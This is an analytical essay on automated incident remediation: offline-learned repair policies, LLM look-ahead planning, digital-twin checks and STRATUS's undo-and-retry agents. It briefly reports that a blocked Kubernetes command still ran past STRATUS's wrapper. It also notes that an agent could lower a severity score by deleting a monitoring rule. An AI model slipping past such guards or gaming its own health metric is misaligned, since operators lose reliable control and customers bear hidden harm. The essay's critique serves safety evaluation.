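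But chance does not explain the results with other budgets. The last column is the measured rate multiplied by the share of decisions that the program did not escalate.

| Budget | Measured rate | Escalated | Measured rate × share not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.078 | 48.2% | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 36.5% | 0.071 |
| 0.20 | 0.162 | 18.4% | 0.132 |

With a test set of the same size, a true rate of 0.05 would almost never be measured as 0.078, so whether the policy kept to its budget depends on what each rate is a share of. If both are shares of all decisions, the policy exceeded the budget at 0.05 and probably at 0.10, and stayed below it at 0.20. If the budget is a share of all decisions but the measured rate is a share of the actions that ran, the last column gives the rate to compare with the budget, and the policy stayed within budget every time. The rate of 0.112 is not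 enough to determine whether the limit held.

The choice of denominator also affects the comparison with the runbook. Suppose the runbook always acts, and someone escalates a random 36.5% of its actions. Its false remediation rate would fall from 0.183 to about 0.116 as a share of all decisions, almost as low as the method's, but would stay at 0.183 as a share of actions that ran. The budget looks safe, and the method looks clearly better than the runbook, only when the rate is measured as a share of all decisions.

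A policy trained on records could easily exceed its limit on the false remediation rate, because training enforces that limit on an estimate of the rate. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* points out that the usual training method, which raises a penalty until the policy complies, does not guarantee compliance even on average when the policy is a neural network. In tests for *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many methods that learn from fixed records broke their cost limits, especially tight ones. The measured rates above would fit that pattern if both are shares of all decisions.

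Across the three budgets, a tighter budget gives a lower false remediation rate and more escalations. An operator can adjust the budget until the actual false remediation rate, measured on incidents not used in training, is acceptable.

### What the records must contain

Any guarantee about a policy learned from records depends on *coverage*, which means that the records include the actions the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. Dai and colleagues assume this and call the assumption unverifiable. The strictest version in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) requires every action to have a positive probability in every situation. A much weaker version requires the records to cover only what one good policy would do, but nobody knows in advance which policy that is.

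The simulated operator chose at random in 25% of decisions, or about 2,080 times, which improved coverage but still left it thin. If each of the 11 fault types could affect any of the 41 services, each combination of fault and service received fewer than five random choices on average. With ten actions in the catalogue, most combinations would have no random trial of a given action.

Real records would be sparser still, because engineers don't try actions at random and mostly choose ones they expect to work. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a trade-off in which concentrating on actions with good results makes the estimates for those actions more precise, but may leave no data on the actions that a new policy would take. Dai and colleagues' penalty for rare actions is a sensible response, since it steers the policy towards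 actions in the records. However, it also means that the policy will seldom find a good action that engineers have overlooked.

Engineers also know things that nobody writes down. Suppose they restart a database only after a colleague has confirmed that a fresh copy is ready to take over. The records show that 95% of restarts went well, so a policy trained on them learns that restarting this database is safe and does it even when no copy is ready. More records of the same kind would only make the policy more confident. The experiment avoids this problem because its simulated operator has no such colleague, but most real deployments would face it.

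*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the same difficulty with doctors, whose choice of treatment depends partly on impressions that are missing from the chart. One remedy is to assume a limit on how strongly the missing information could influence both choice and outcome, and calculate a range of results. If the estimated false remediation rate is 8%, but a modest hidden influence would allow anything from 5% to 20%, the operator should not rely on the rate staying within a 10% budget. Someone still has to choose the limit, but the operator can see how much the results depend on it.

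New decisions correct only some of the program's mistakes. If it wrongly considers an action safe, it runs the action and sees the damage. But it never runs an action it wrongly considers dangerous, so it gets no evidence that the action is safe unless an engineer tries it after an escalation. Saketos and colleagues face the reverse problem. Their system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it, so its overconfidence can go uncorrected.

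### Five predictors that learned from the same records

Dai and colleagues expect the five outcome predictors to disagree sharply about a new kind of fault, which would trigger escalation. Disagreement is a reasonable warning sign if the predictors make different mistakes. But all five learned from the same records, so they share any gaps in those records.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for this in a study of AI judges. With J predictors whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, and no other systematic differences between them, the expected disagreement is

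E[D] = σ² · (J − 1)/J · (1 − ρ)

Suppose five predictors estimate an action's chance of success, and each is typically off by 0.2. If their errors are independent, each estimate typically differs from the group's average by about 0.18, and the average is off by about 0.09. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical difference falls to about 0.06, but the error of the average rises to about 0.19. A system that uses this difference as its measure of uncertainty, with a threshold of 0.1, would reject the action in the first case, even though the average is more accurate there, and allow it in the second.

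Programs that work differently can still make many of the same errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two quite different programs to rate the severity of 82,332 samples of network traffic, many of them attacks. Each program was wrong in almost 20% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. About 41% of dangerous underestimates occurred while the programs agreed, so a safeguard that reacts only to disagreement would have missed them. After a rule corrected most of the cases in which the programs disagreed, that share rose to 90.6%. Making one of the programs more accurate reduced disagreement and increased the share of errors on which both agreed.

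Predictors for services may be especially prone to this if they use graph neural networks, which suit dependency data because they pass information along a graph's connections. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained groups of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members converged on nearly the same predictions. On a road network, the group's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, even far from its data points. Groups of ten did no better, and neither did groups of five when the test data differed from the training data.

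More data of the same kind may not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example that is easy to adapt to databases. Suppose a database may have a defect that makes restarts fail at peak load but has no effect at night, and every restart on record happened at night. A thousand more night-time restarts would provide no information about the defect, while a single restart at peak load could reveal it. Young also shows that disagreement among a group of predictors can fall to zero without reducing this uncertainty.

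Using different types of predictor is only a partial remedy. When McDonnell and colleagues replaced one of their two programs with another type, dangerous underestimates fell by 0.64 percentage points on the network data but rose by 3.1 points on hospital records, where the new program made much the same mistakes as the one that remained. They recommend measuring how often the predictors are wrong together before relying on their disagreement. An operator can also count how often the records contain the proposed action on the same service under a similar load, and escalate when the count is close to zero, even if the predictors agree.

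## Searching for a better action by predicting outcomes and asking for feedback

Dai and colleagues' program picks from a fixed catalogue of repairs. A language model can also write actions that no catalogue contains, but these have no records of past outcomes. The model can instead predict the outcome of each of several candidates and select the one with the best prediction. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) develops such a method for recovering IT systems after a security breach. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), the system withholds the action and collects outside feedback when the predictions are inconsistent.

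This is close to the feedback loop that Hamadanian and colleagues called for in 2023, but it searches for a faster recovery rather than a less risky one. Both methods only advise a security operator, who decides what to run.

### Counting the actions left until recovery

Both methods describe the state of a recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether the operators have stopped the intrusion from spreading, found out how far it reached, preserved the evidence, removed the intruder's access, closed the weakness and restored service. The recovery is complete when all six answers are yes, and the *recovery time* is the number of actions it takes to reach that state.

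The model is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the full model. Hammar and colleagues trained it further on 68,000 examples of incidents with correct answers. They based 500 of these on a test network and had two larger language models generate the rest. Before planning, the 2025 method looks up current security information about anything it identifies in the logs.

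At each step, the model writes several candidate actions. For each one, it predicts the new answers to the six questions, writes a next action, and repeats this until all six answers are yes. The method selects the candidate with the shortest imagined recovery, averaged over several attempts. In the tests, the model wrote three candidates and imagined three recoveries for each. If the recoveries after one candidate take 5, 6 and 7 actions and those after another take 4, 5 and 6, the method prefers the second because its average is 5 rather than 6.

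This should filter out what the researchers call *hallucinated* actions, which sound plausible but don't help the system recover. An imagined recovery that starts with such an action should take one more action than necessary.

The score has no separate term for harm. Shutting down a service that customers need counts as one action, the same as copying a log file, unless the model predicts extra work to repair the damage. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, a 2026 follow-up, uses instructions for predicting the next state that allow an answer to change from no to yes but never back, so a predicted recovery cannot include an action that undoes earlier progress.

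### How accurate the predictions have to be

Hammar and colleagues prove that if at least one candidate is useful, the 2025 method will select a useful one whenever

δ > 2η · J · (J̃ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in remaining recovery time that any useful action achieves. J is the longest expected recovery from any state, and J̃ is the longest according to the model. The error η is the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, and the bound must hold for every state and action. The proof also assumes enough simulated recoveries to average out random variation.

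This condition is very strict. If every useful action saves at least one step and the longest recovery takes six, η must be below 1/84, or about 1.2%. The 2026 follow-up found that a similarly trained model predicted all six answers correctly 98% of the time. A model that puts 98% probability on the correct state has an η of 4%, over three times the limit. The 98% figure may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the test examples came from the same mostly machine-written collection as the training examples.

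The other danger is that every candidate is hallucinated. If each of the N candidates has an independent probability *h* of being hallucinated, the chance that all of them are is hᴺ. To estimate *h*, the researchers checked 30 sampled actions by hand or against known answers. With a sample this small, they have to add 28 percentage points to the measured rate to get an upper bound with 99% confidence. If 6 of the 30 were hallucinated, the measured rate would be 20%, and *h* could be as high as 48%. The chance that all candidates are hallucinated would then be at most 11% with three candidates and below 0.1% with ten.

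In the tests, the hallucination rate fell roughly in a straight line as the number of candidates grew, much more slowly than this bound. Hammar and colleagues attribute the difference to having only three imagined recoveries per candidate. Another likely reason is that some incidents are harder than others. For example, if the rate is 5% in half of incidents and 35% in the other half, the average is 20%. If every incident had that average rate, the chance that three candidates are all hallucinated would be 0.8%, but the true chance is 2.2%, almost all of it from the hard incidents.

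### Withholding an action when predictions disagree

The 2026 method compares the predicted remaining times T₁ to T_N of the N candidates. Its *consistency* measure is

C = exp( −(β / N) · Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)² )

where T̄ is the average prediction and β sets how fast C falls as the predictions spread out. C is 1 if all the predictions are equal and close to 0 if they differ widely. If C is above a threshold, the method selects the candidate with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it withholds that candidate and asks for feedback on it, for instance from an expert or a digital twin, which can score the action by simulation as in GuardedAct. The method adds the feedback to the model's context, and the model writes new candidates. Hammar and colleagues suggest that an operator can stop the loop if it has not settled within about two to ten rounds.

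The tests used 0.9 for both β and the threshold, which requires almost complete agreement. With three candidates, predictions pass only if the longest and shortest are at most 0.84 actions apart, so whole-number predictions must be identical. The paper gives 10, 11 and 12 as an example of similar predictions, but their consistency is 0.548, so the action would be withheld at the tested threshold.

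Under this measure, a clear winner also counts as a sign of confusion. If one candidate is excellent and two are poor, with predictions of 4, 9 and 9, C is 0.007 and the method withholds the excellent one. When a set does pass, its predictions are so close together that choosing the best saves less than one action. Most of the benefit of comparing candidates may therefore come from deciding which action to get feedback on.

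### A round of feedback, with invented numbers

In this illustrative example, an intruder has changed a server, and the model proposes three actions. The threshold and β are both 0.9, as in the tests.

| Round | Candidate | Predicted actions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore the server from last night's backup | 4.0 |
| 1 | Disconnect the server from the network | 6.0 |
| 1 | Reset all passwords | 8.0 |
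| 2 | Disconnect the server at the switch | 5.0 |
| 2 | Block its connections at the firewall | 5.3 |
| 2 | Move it to an isolated network | 5.3 |

In the first round, the average is 6 and the average squared difference is 2.67, so C = exp(−0.9 × 2.67) = 0.09. The method withholds the restore, which has the shortest prediction, and tries it in a digital twin. The restored copy still contains the intruder's changes because last night's backup ran after the break-in. The method adds this result to the model's context.

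All three candidates in the second round isolate the server first. Their average squared difference is 0.02, so C is 0.98 and the method selects disconnecting the server at the switch. Its predicted recovery is one action longer than the restore's, but only because the first prediction was wrong. Without the check, this mistake would have led the method to select the restore.

### What the threshold guarantees

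To choose the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which the action the method would select was hallucinated. They calculated the consistency of each set and placed the threshold so that a new set of this kind would pass at most 5% of the time. For 100 sets, the general rule places the threshold at the 96th-lowest consistency. The guarantee assumes that the new set comes from the same distribution as the 100. The 5% limit applies to the average over possible samples of 100 sets, and about one sample in 20 would give a threshold that lets through more than 8.9% of hallucinated selections.

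The guarantee limits the share of hallucinated selections that pass, although the paper describes it as a limit on the probability of hallucination. An operator wants to know what share of passing actions are hallucinated, which also depends on how many good selections pass. Suppose 30% of selections are hallucinated and 5% of those pass. If 60% of the good selections also pass, 3% of passing actions are hallucinated. If only 10% of the good selections pass, the share rises to 18%, even though the guarantee holds in both cases.

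A further result concerns learning from feedback. *Regret* is the total progress lost over K rounds compared with always choosing the best action, and on average it is at most

C₀ · √( |A| · K · ln K )

where |A| is the number of feasible actions and C₀ is a constant. The proof assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. It also assumes that the feedback is a number that is correct on average. Neither assumption is safe for a language model that reads written comments. With 10 possible actions and C₀ set to 1, as in the paper's plot, the bound after ten rounds is about 15 actions, or 1.5 per round. That is a large loss when a whole recovery may need only six. In the experiment, regret levelled off after eight rounds, which is better evidence that the feedback helps.

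### Results on recorded incidents

Both papers use logs from 25 incidents in four public collections, and the 2025 evaluation adds five false alarms. The researchers wrote the correct recovery plans by hand for comparison. An action with unnecessary steps counts as two actions. The table gives the 2025 results.

| Method | Recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
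| Full 2025 method | 13.46 | 8.40 | 3.00% |
| Without looking up security information | 14.68 | 9.58 | 4.13% |
| Without look-ahead | 20.87 | 15.91 | 7.75% |
| Without the extra training | 25.68 | 20.48 | 12.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.12 | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full size) | 17.09 | 11.99 | 4.48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.26 | 4.21% |

The paper labels the ineffective actions as percentages, but they are probably counts. In every row, the figure is about 5 less than the recovery time. If only 8.4% of roughly 13 actions were ineffective, about 12 would have been useful, and a recovery with six questions to settle is unlikely to need that many. If the figures are counts, the best method in the table still spends more than half of its recovery time on ineffective actions.

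Look-ahead helps the small model, since removing it adds more than seven actions. The larger models had neither look-ahead nor the extra training, so the comparison cannot show whether a small model is better for this job or whether a larger one would gain as much. The larger models also date from 2025, and newer models are stronger.

The 2026 method reduced the average recovery time to 12.02, which is 26% below Gemini's. Without look-ahead and feedback, the recovery time rose to 21. When the method did not withhold actions, the hallucination rate rose from 2% to 6%. The method asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary, so about half of the actions it withheld were false blocks.

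Part of this improvement comes from outside information. The feedback was a written explanation of why an action was effective or ineffective, and the paper doesn't mention giving any to the larger models. The feedback was also apparently always correct, whereas a digital twin with a missing service would sometimes produce an equally clear but wrong explanation that a harmful action works.

### One model in three roles

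In both methods, the same model proposes the actions, predicts their effects and decides when the recovery is finished, so one mistake can affect all three steps. Suppose the model wrongly infers that an intruder reached only one server. It proposes three ways to isolate that server, predicts that each will contain the intrusion, and later reports that the recovery is complete. Because the predictions all agree, they never trigger a request for feedback that could correct the mistake.

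The calibration accounts for mistakes like this only at the rate they occurred in the 100 examples. It would not help with a new kind of fault, such as the protocol defect behind the Tokyo outage.

As with Dai and colleagues' five predictors, agreement between predictions cannot reveal a shared mistake, so a wrapper needs evidence from outside the model even when the predictions are consistent. To limit computation, it could check a random sample of the passing actions in a digital twin, which would also show how often consistent predictions are wrong.

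The 2026 follow-up gets feedback from the live system. The model predicts which security alerts should appear after an action and compares them with the alerts that do appear. If they differ, GPT-5.2, a larger model, revises the assumption about the intrusion. The average recovery time was 10.3 with this correction and 12.6 without it. This feedback arrives only after the action has run, unlike a check in a twin.

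The alert predictions were also much less accurate than the six answers, which were 98% accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the alert predictions scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for the most common kinds of intrusion and 0.57 for normal activity. A mismatch may therefore be due more to an error in the prediction than to a problem with the action.

### Why a longer list can lead to a worse choice

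Selecting the action with the best prediction favours candidates whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose every candidate would leave six more actions to complete the recovery, and the predictions are typically off by one in either direction. The lowest of three predictions will average 5.2 and the lowest of ten will average 4.5, but the recovery will still take six more actions.

The effect is more serious if some errors hide harm. In an invented example, each candidate has a 75% chance of being sound, a 20% chance of making no progress and a 5% chance of being a *false shortcut*. A false shortcut looks faster than any sound action because the model's prediction leaves out a harmful side effect, so the search selects one whenever the list contains one.

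| Candidates | Sound action selected | No progress | False shortcut selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| 10 | 60% | under 0.1% | 40% |

More candidates almost eliminate the risk of making no progress, which is the risk that the 2025 bound covers. But the chance of harm rises from 5% to 40%, and the chance of a sound action is highest with two candidates. If the bound and the hallucination rate counted only actions that make no progress, both would improve with each row of the table.

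Running new simulations of the selected action corrects optimism due to chance but not optimism due to a false shortcut, because the model will omit the same side effect again. A separate check on each candidate helps more. If the check removes nine out of ten false shortcuts and its misses are independent, the chance of selecting a false shortcut from ten candidates falls to 5%, the same as for a single unchecked candidate. To keep the risk constant, the operator would have to improve the check as the list grows.

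The risk builds up over repeated rounds, as it does in the search that the 2023 proposal describes. If ten hallucinated actions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Good feedback lowers this risk by improving the proposals, but it also shows the model why an action failed the check, and a revised action may then pass and still do the same harm.

A wrapper could count the rounds and apply a stricter threshold to each. To keep the total risk over ten rounds below 5%, it would have to let through only about 0.5% of bad selections per round. The rule in the 2026 paper needs at least 199 calibration sets to be that strict, and with 100 it would withhold every action. Escalating after two or three rounds is more practical.

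### Checking every candidate in a digital twin

Two later systems do not rely on the model to predict what a command will do. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) runs the candidate actions in a copy of a five-server network and excludes any that fail. This method recovered the system in about 90% of runs. Four frontier models recovered it in fewer than 75%, and two earlier methods, one of which is apparently the 2025 look-ahead method, recovered it in 50% to 65%. Many actions that look good in a predicted recovery evidently fail when they are run.

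*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a larger digital twin with about 33 components. If every candidate fails in the twin, the system runs none of them and reports that planning failed. The system succeeded in 86% to 90% of runs, compared with 60% to 72% for the best frontier model in each scenario.

Both studies use the same twin to filter actions and to measure the results. A method that discards whatever fails in the twin will do well there, and any fault in the twin will affect both the filtering and the results. The success rates therefore show that the search can find commands that work in the twin, but not how often those commands would fail or do harm in the original system.

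The larger system's check can block many good actions because it rejects a candidate if any command fails in any of the imagined recoveries that follow it, even a command that might never run. With two recoveries of six actions each, and a 95% chance that each action passes, a sound candidate would pass only 54% of the time. Two sound candidates would both be rejected 21% of the time. Checking only the next action would block fewer good ones, but it could miss an action that makes later steps impossible.

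### Time spent searching

In both of the original methods, planning time grows in proportion to the number of candidates if one processor evaluates them in turn, but stays nearly constant if several processors work in parallel. The 2026 follow-up took about 20 minutes to plan five actions on one graphics processor. The system with 33 components took 80 to 107 minutes, in most cases longer than the frontier models, although the commands it selected then ran in under three minutes. These delays may be acceptable after a breach, since the average time to respond and recover is 73 days, according to a survey cited in the 2025 paper.

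An outage leaves far less time. At the follow-up's pace of about four minutes per action, a search could finish before an engineer who is 12 minutes away arrives, but it might not be worthwhile. In the worked decision from the first section, acting at once has an expected loss of 9.8 if the chance of harm is 5%. A four-minute search that halves that chance raises the expected loss to 10.2, because the outage continues during the search. If the chance of harm starts at 10%, the same search reduces the expected loss from 15.8 to 13.2, slightly below the 14 for waiting. A quick estimate of the first candidate's risk could therefore help in deciding whether to search at all.

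## STRATUS: trying an action and undoing it if the system gets worse

STRATUS, a group of language-model agents for cloud services, assesses an action after running it, whereas the methods described so far do so beforehand, using a simulation, past records or a model's prediction. The agents run a mitigation on the live system, check whether the system has got worse, and reverse the change if it has. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) expect engineers to fall behind as clouds grow, so they want the agents to handle failures without human intervention.

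STRATUS has four agents. The detection agent notices a failure, the diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause, the mitigation agent plans and runs commands, and the undo agent reverses them. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read data. An ordinary program, built as a state machine, decides which agent runs next.

### Severity that never rises, at least between attempts

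STRATUS's developers define the severity of a system state *s* as

μ(s) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability) and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, but the paper gives no values for them. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite.

The mitigation agent runs each plan as a *transaction*, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It records the current state s_pre, then runs up to K commands in order, leaving the system in a new state s_post. If the system is still up and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre), the transaction *commits* and the changes stay. Otherwise it *aborts*, and the undo agent restores s_pre.

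The resulting property is called *transactional no-regression*. If *b* is the severity when the detection agent first observes the failure, then every externally visible state *s* has severity μ(s) ≤ *b*. The visible states are the initial state, any state after a read-only action, and any state after a transaction has committed or aborted, but not states in the middle of a transaction.

The proof is a short induction. Severity starts at *b*, and reading data does not change it. A committed transaction leaves severity no higher than it was before, and an aborted one returns it to exactly where it was, so severity never exceeds *b* after any visible step.

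STRATUS ignores severity in the middle of a transaction because a good mitigation can make the system temporarily worse. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. An agent that stopped when severity first rose would abandon this mitigation. In another example, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

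The proof needs three assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How STRATUS tries to ensure it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer exclusivity | Only one agent at a time can change the system | The state machine never runs the mitigation and undo agents together |
| Faithful undo | An undo restores the recorded state exactly | Every permitted action must have a matching undo |
| Bounded risk window | A transaction contains at most K commands | K is 20, since success rates level off after about 15 steps |

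The last of these limits commands, not minutes. A single command can start a deployment that takes half an hour.

### Permitted commands and the undo stack

A wrapper checks each of the agent's Kubernetes commands. It blocks deleting a namespace, which would remove all of an application's resources at once. It also blocks interactive sessions and several commands joined on one line, because nobody can check every possible combination. Some of these rules prevent delays more than damage, since about 10% of the agent's commands would have hung without them.

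Where Kubernetes supports it, the agent first does a dry run, which returns the result of a command without making the change. STRATUS is also meant to reject destructive actions or replace them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Each time the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS saves the earlier state of the affected resource on a stack. The undo agent restores the saved states in order, starting with the most recent. Kubernetes suits this method because it continually adjusts the running system to match a stored description, so restoring the old description makes Kubernetes rebuild the old arrangement.

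Undoing an action does not always restore the system exactly. The paper's example of the stack includes deleting a pod. Kubernetes can start an identical pod, but it cannot recover what existed only in the old one's memory. Chen and colleagues accept that a perfect undo is impractical when applications keep their own state or interact with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. However, the proof depends on every undo being exact.

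### One mitigation, from failed attempt to repair

The paper includes the full log of one repair. Someone has redeployed a hotel-booking test application without its *storage classes*, the settings that tell Kubernetes where to create disks. Six databases cannot start, and all 117 test requests fail.

The mitigation agent first identifies Consul, the program that services use to find each other, as the cause and reports a solution without changing anything. The test requests still fail. It then reads the logs of another service and finds that a database is waiting for a storage class named "geo-storage". It creates the class but selects Amazon's disk service, which this cluster does not use. The wrapper's rules list the form of command it used as blocked, but the command still runs, perhaps because the agent supplied the input in the same line. The database still does not start, and the agent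 wrongly concludes that Kubernetes cannot recognise the new class.

After this attempt fails, the undo agent takes the one recorded change off the stack and deletes the storage class. Kubernetes does not allow anyone to change the disk service of an existing class, so leaving the faulty class in place would have blocked the correct repair.

The second attempt starts with a summary of the first, including its mistakes. The agent restarts Consul, which does not help. It then lists the existing storage classes, sees which disk service they use, and creates all six missing classes with that service. STRATUS waits 300 seconds, and every test request succeeds.

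In the log, STRATUS applied a stricter test than its commit rule. It undid the first attempt because the failure was still there, not because severity had risen. A useless storage class probably leaves severity unchanged, so the commit rule would have committed the attempt and left the obstacle in place. STRATUS kept the needless restart of Consul because it was part of the attempt that succeeded.

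### Results on two benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on mitigation problems from AIOpsLab and from ITBench, a similar benchmark developed by IBM. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Benchmark | Agent | Solved | Mean time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (13 problems) | STRATUS | 69.2% | 812 s | $0.88 |
| | AIOpsLab's own agent | 46.2% | 223 s | $0.21 |
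| | Flash | 38.5% | 154 s | $0.15 |
| | ReAct | 23.1% | 46 s | $0.11 |
| ITBench (18 problems) | STRATUS | 50.0% | 1,721 s | $6.11 |
| | ITBench's own agent | 9.2% | 252 s | not reported |

With weaker models, STRATUS also did better than the benchmarks' own agents, but it solved far fewer problems than with stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, it solved 23.1% of the AIOpsLab problems.

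The AIOpsLab problems are all mistakes in configuration, deployment or database access, such as a wrong network port, a service scaled down to zero copies or a revoked database permission. Restoring an old description works well for these faults. None of the 13 involves an overload, where the system may not return to its earlier condition even after the agent restores the settings.

The average time combines a fast group and a slow group. STRATUS solved six problems in under four minutes each. It took 11 to 33 minutes to solve three more, and spent 22 to 35 minutes on each of the four it failed to solve. In the worked decision from the first section, the engineer arrives after 12 minutes, so she would often find the agent still experimenting on the live system. A time limit on the whole search would prevent that.

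### How much the undo contributes

The developers also tested STRATUS in two other ways. In one, it could retry but not undo, so each new attempt started from whatever state the last one had left the system in. In the other, it had only one attempt per problem.

| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

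On AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed mitigations make the system harder and harder to repair, as the faulty storage class would have done. When it could undo failed attempts, STRATUS retried at least once in over 80% of the problems and at least five times in over 30%.

On ITBench, the undo made no difference. In eight problems, the agent found that restarting the affected pods removed the injected fault, because the program injecting it did not recognise the new pods. A real misconfiguration or a broken disk would remain after a restart. ITBench is therefore a poor test of both STRATUS's success rate and the value of undoing.

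The evidence for the undo is that STRATUS solved six more AIOpsLab problems with it than without it. This gap is unlikely to be pure chance, although STRATUS's results are sensitive to other settings. Raising the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 0.2 reduced the success rate from 69.2% to 51.3%. But even at the worst temperature tested, the success rate was 33.3%, higher than the 23.1% without the undo.

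Both benchmarks measure only whether the agent repaired the fault. The paper does not report how often an attempt made the system worse, how often an undo failed to restore it, or how many user requests failed between the attempt and the undo. An operator would need these figures to estimate the risk of letting STRATUS run.

### Searching on the live system

Undo and retry is a form of safe-action search that uses the live system instead of a digital twin. Actions run against the real services, so a service missing from a dependency graph can't distort the result. The disadvantage is that a harmful action can affect customers before it is undone.

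The worked decision shows why the trade can still be a good one. At the higher harm estimate, acting had an expected loss of 15.8 units, compared with 14 for waiting, mostly because a harmful action meant a loss of 122. Suppose the agent can undo the harm, but only after the outage has been twice as bad for five minutes, which is how long STRATUS waited before judging the second attempt in the log. The engineer then repairs the original fault as usual, so the loss from a harmful action drops to 19 and the expected loss of acting falls to 5.5.

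| Share of harmful actions that the undo reverses | Expected loss of acting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8 |
| 18% | about 14, the same as waiting |
| 80% | 7.6 |
| 100% | 5.5 |

Even an unreliable undo can therefore justify acting. However, the table assumes that the harm an undo fails to reverse is no worse than average, and it is probably worse. Lost customer data, for example, is both more harmful and harder to restore than a wrong port number.

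Each new attempt adds to the risk of permanent harm, as in the searches described earlier. Simulation and undo would work well together because a simulation could exclude actions that might do permanent damage, and the undo could correct reversible mistakes that the simulation missed.

### An undo that leaves 240 orders missing

In this invented example, an online shop has a slow checkout and a severity of 15. At 02:00, the mitigation agent saves the payment service's settings and points the service at a different database. That database is faster, but the rest of the shop does not read from it. Over the next six minutes, 240 customers pay and receive a confirmation by email, but their orders never reach the warehouse.

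Alerts from the warehouse raise severity to 24. At 02:06, the undo agent restores the saved settings and severity returns to 15. The visible record starts and ends at a severity of 15, so STRATUS has satisfied transactional no-regression. But 240 people have paid for goods that nobody will send, and restoring the settings does not move their orders or recall the emails.

The property does not limit what happens during those six minutes. A transaction could take down the entire shop, and the visible severity would still never exceed 15 as long as the undo restored the recorded state. Customers would experience the outage even though the other agents would not see the intermediate states.

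Now suppose that an engineer raises a connection limit in the same settings at 02:04. The undo restores the version from 02:00 and removes her change. STRATUS's lock does not prevent this, because it only stops STRATUS's own agents from writing at the same time and does not cover engineers, deployment programs or automatic scaling.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this kind of conflict on files and databases. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the whole saved file erased that person's work in all eight tests. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added later. Both undos restored the starting state exactly, so comparing the result with that state would not have revealed the lost data.

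One partial remedy is for the program to refuse to undo the agent's edit if the file has changed since. This protects the later work but leaves the agent's mistake in place. Another is to merge the versions. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, merging removed the agent's edit and kept the person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, the program left the decision to a person.

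### Severity changes that the agent did not cause

The proof assumes that only the agents change the system. During an outage, however, a memory leak can continue and traffic can change, so severity can exceed *b* while the agents are only reading logs.

This also makes the commit rule unreliable. Suppose a system has 12 alerts, each adding 1 to its severity. The agent's change causes three new alerts, but a surge in traffic ends and five old ones clear. Severity falls to 10, so STRATUS keeps a harmful change. Now suppose a useful change clears two alerts while the fault spreads and causes four more. Severity rises to 14, so STRATUS reverses the useful change. Some incidents also end without intervention, so the agent will sometimes get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Where the system allows it, it would be fairer to compare the changed part with a similar part that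 the agent left alone.

Because severity is a sum, an agent can also lower it while making one kind of harm worse. Depending on the weights, clearing three minor alerts can outweigh breaking an important promise to customers. Deleting a monitoring rule also lowers the score, though it helps no one.

STRATUS's commit rule can only react to damage that the severity score registers. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes failures in which a service keeps running and looks healthy even though, for instance, a fallback mode has relaxed its security policy. STRATUS would commit such a change. Its developers recognise that hidden side effects can build up and suggest that no-regression guards against them, but it cannot do so when the score misses the damage.

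Undoing an action may also fail to undo its consequences. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a hotel application receives 3,000 requests per second. Its services time out calls after 50 milliseconds and retry them up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes the calls time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. If a trial mitigation caused that shortage, the overload would continue even after the undo agent restored every setting.

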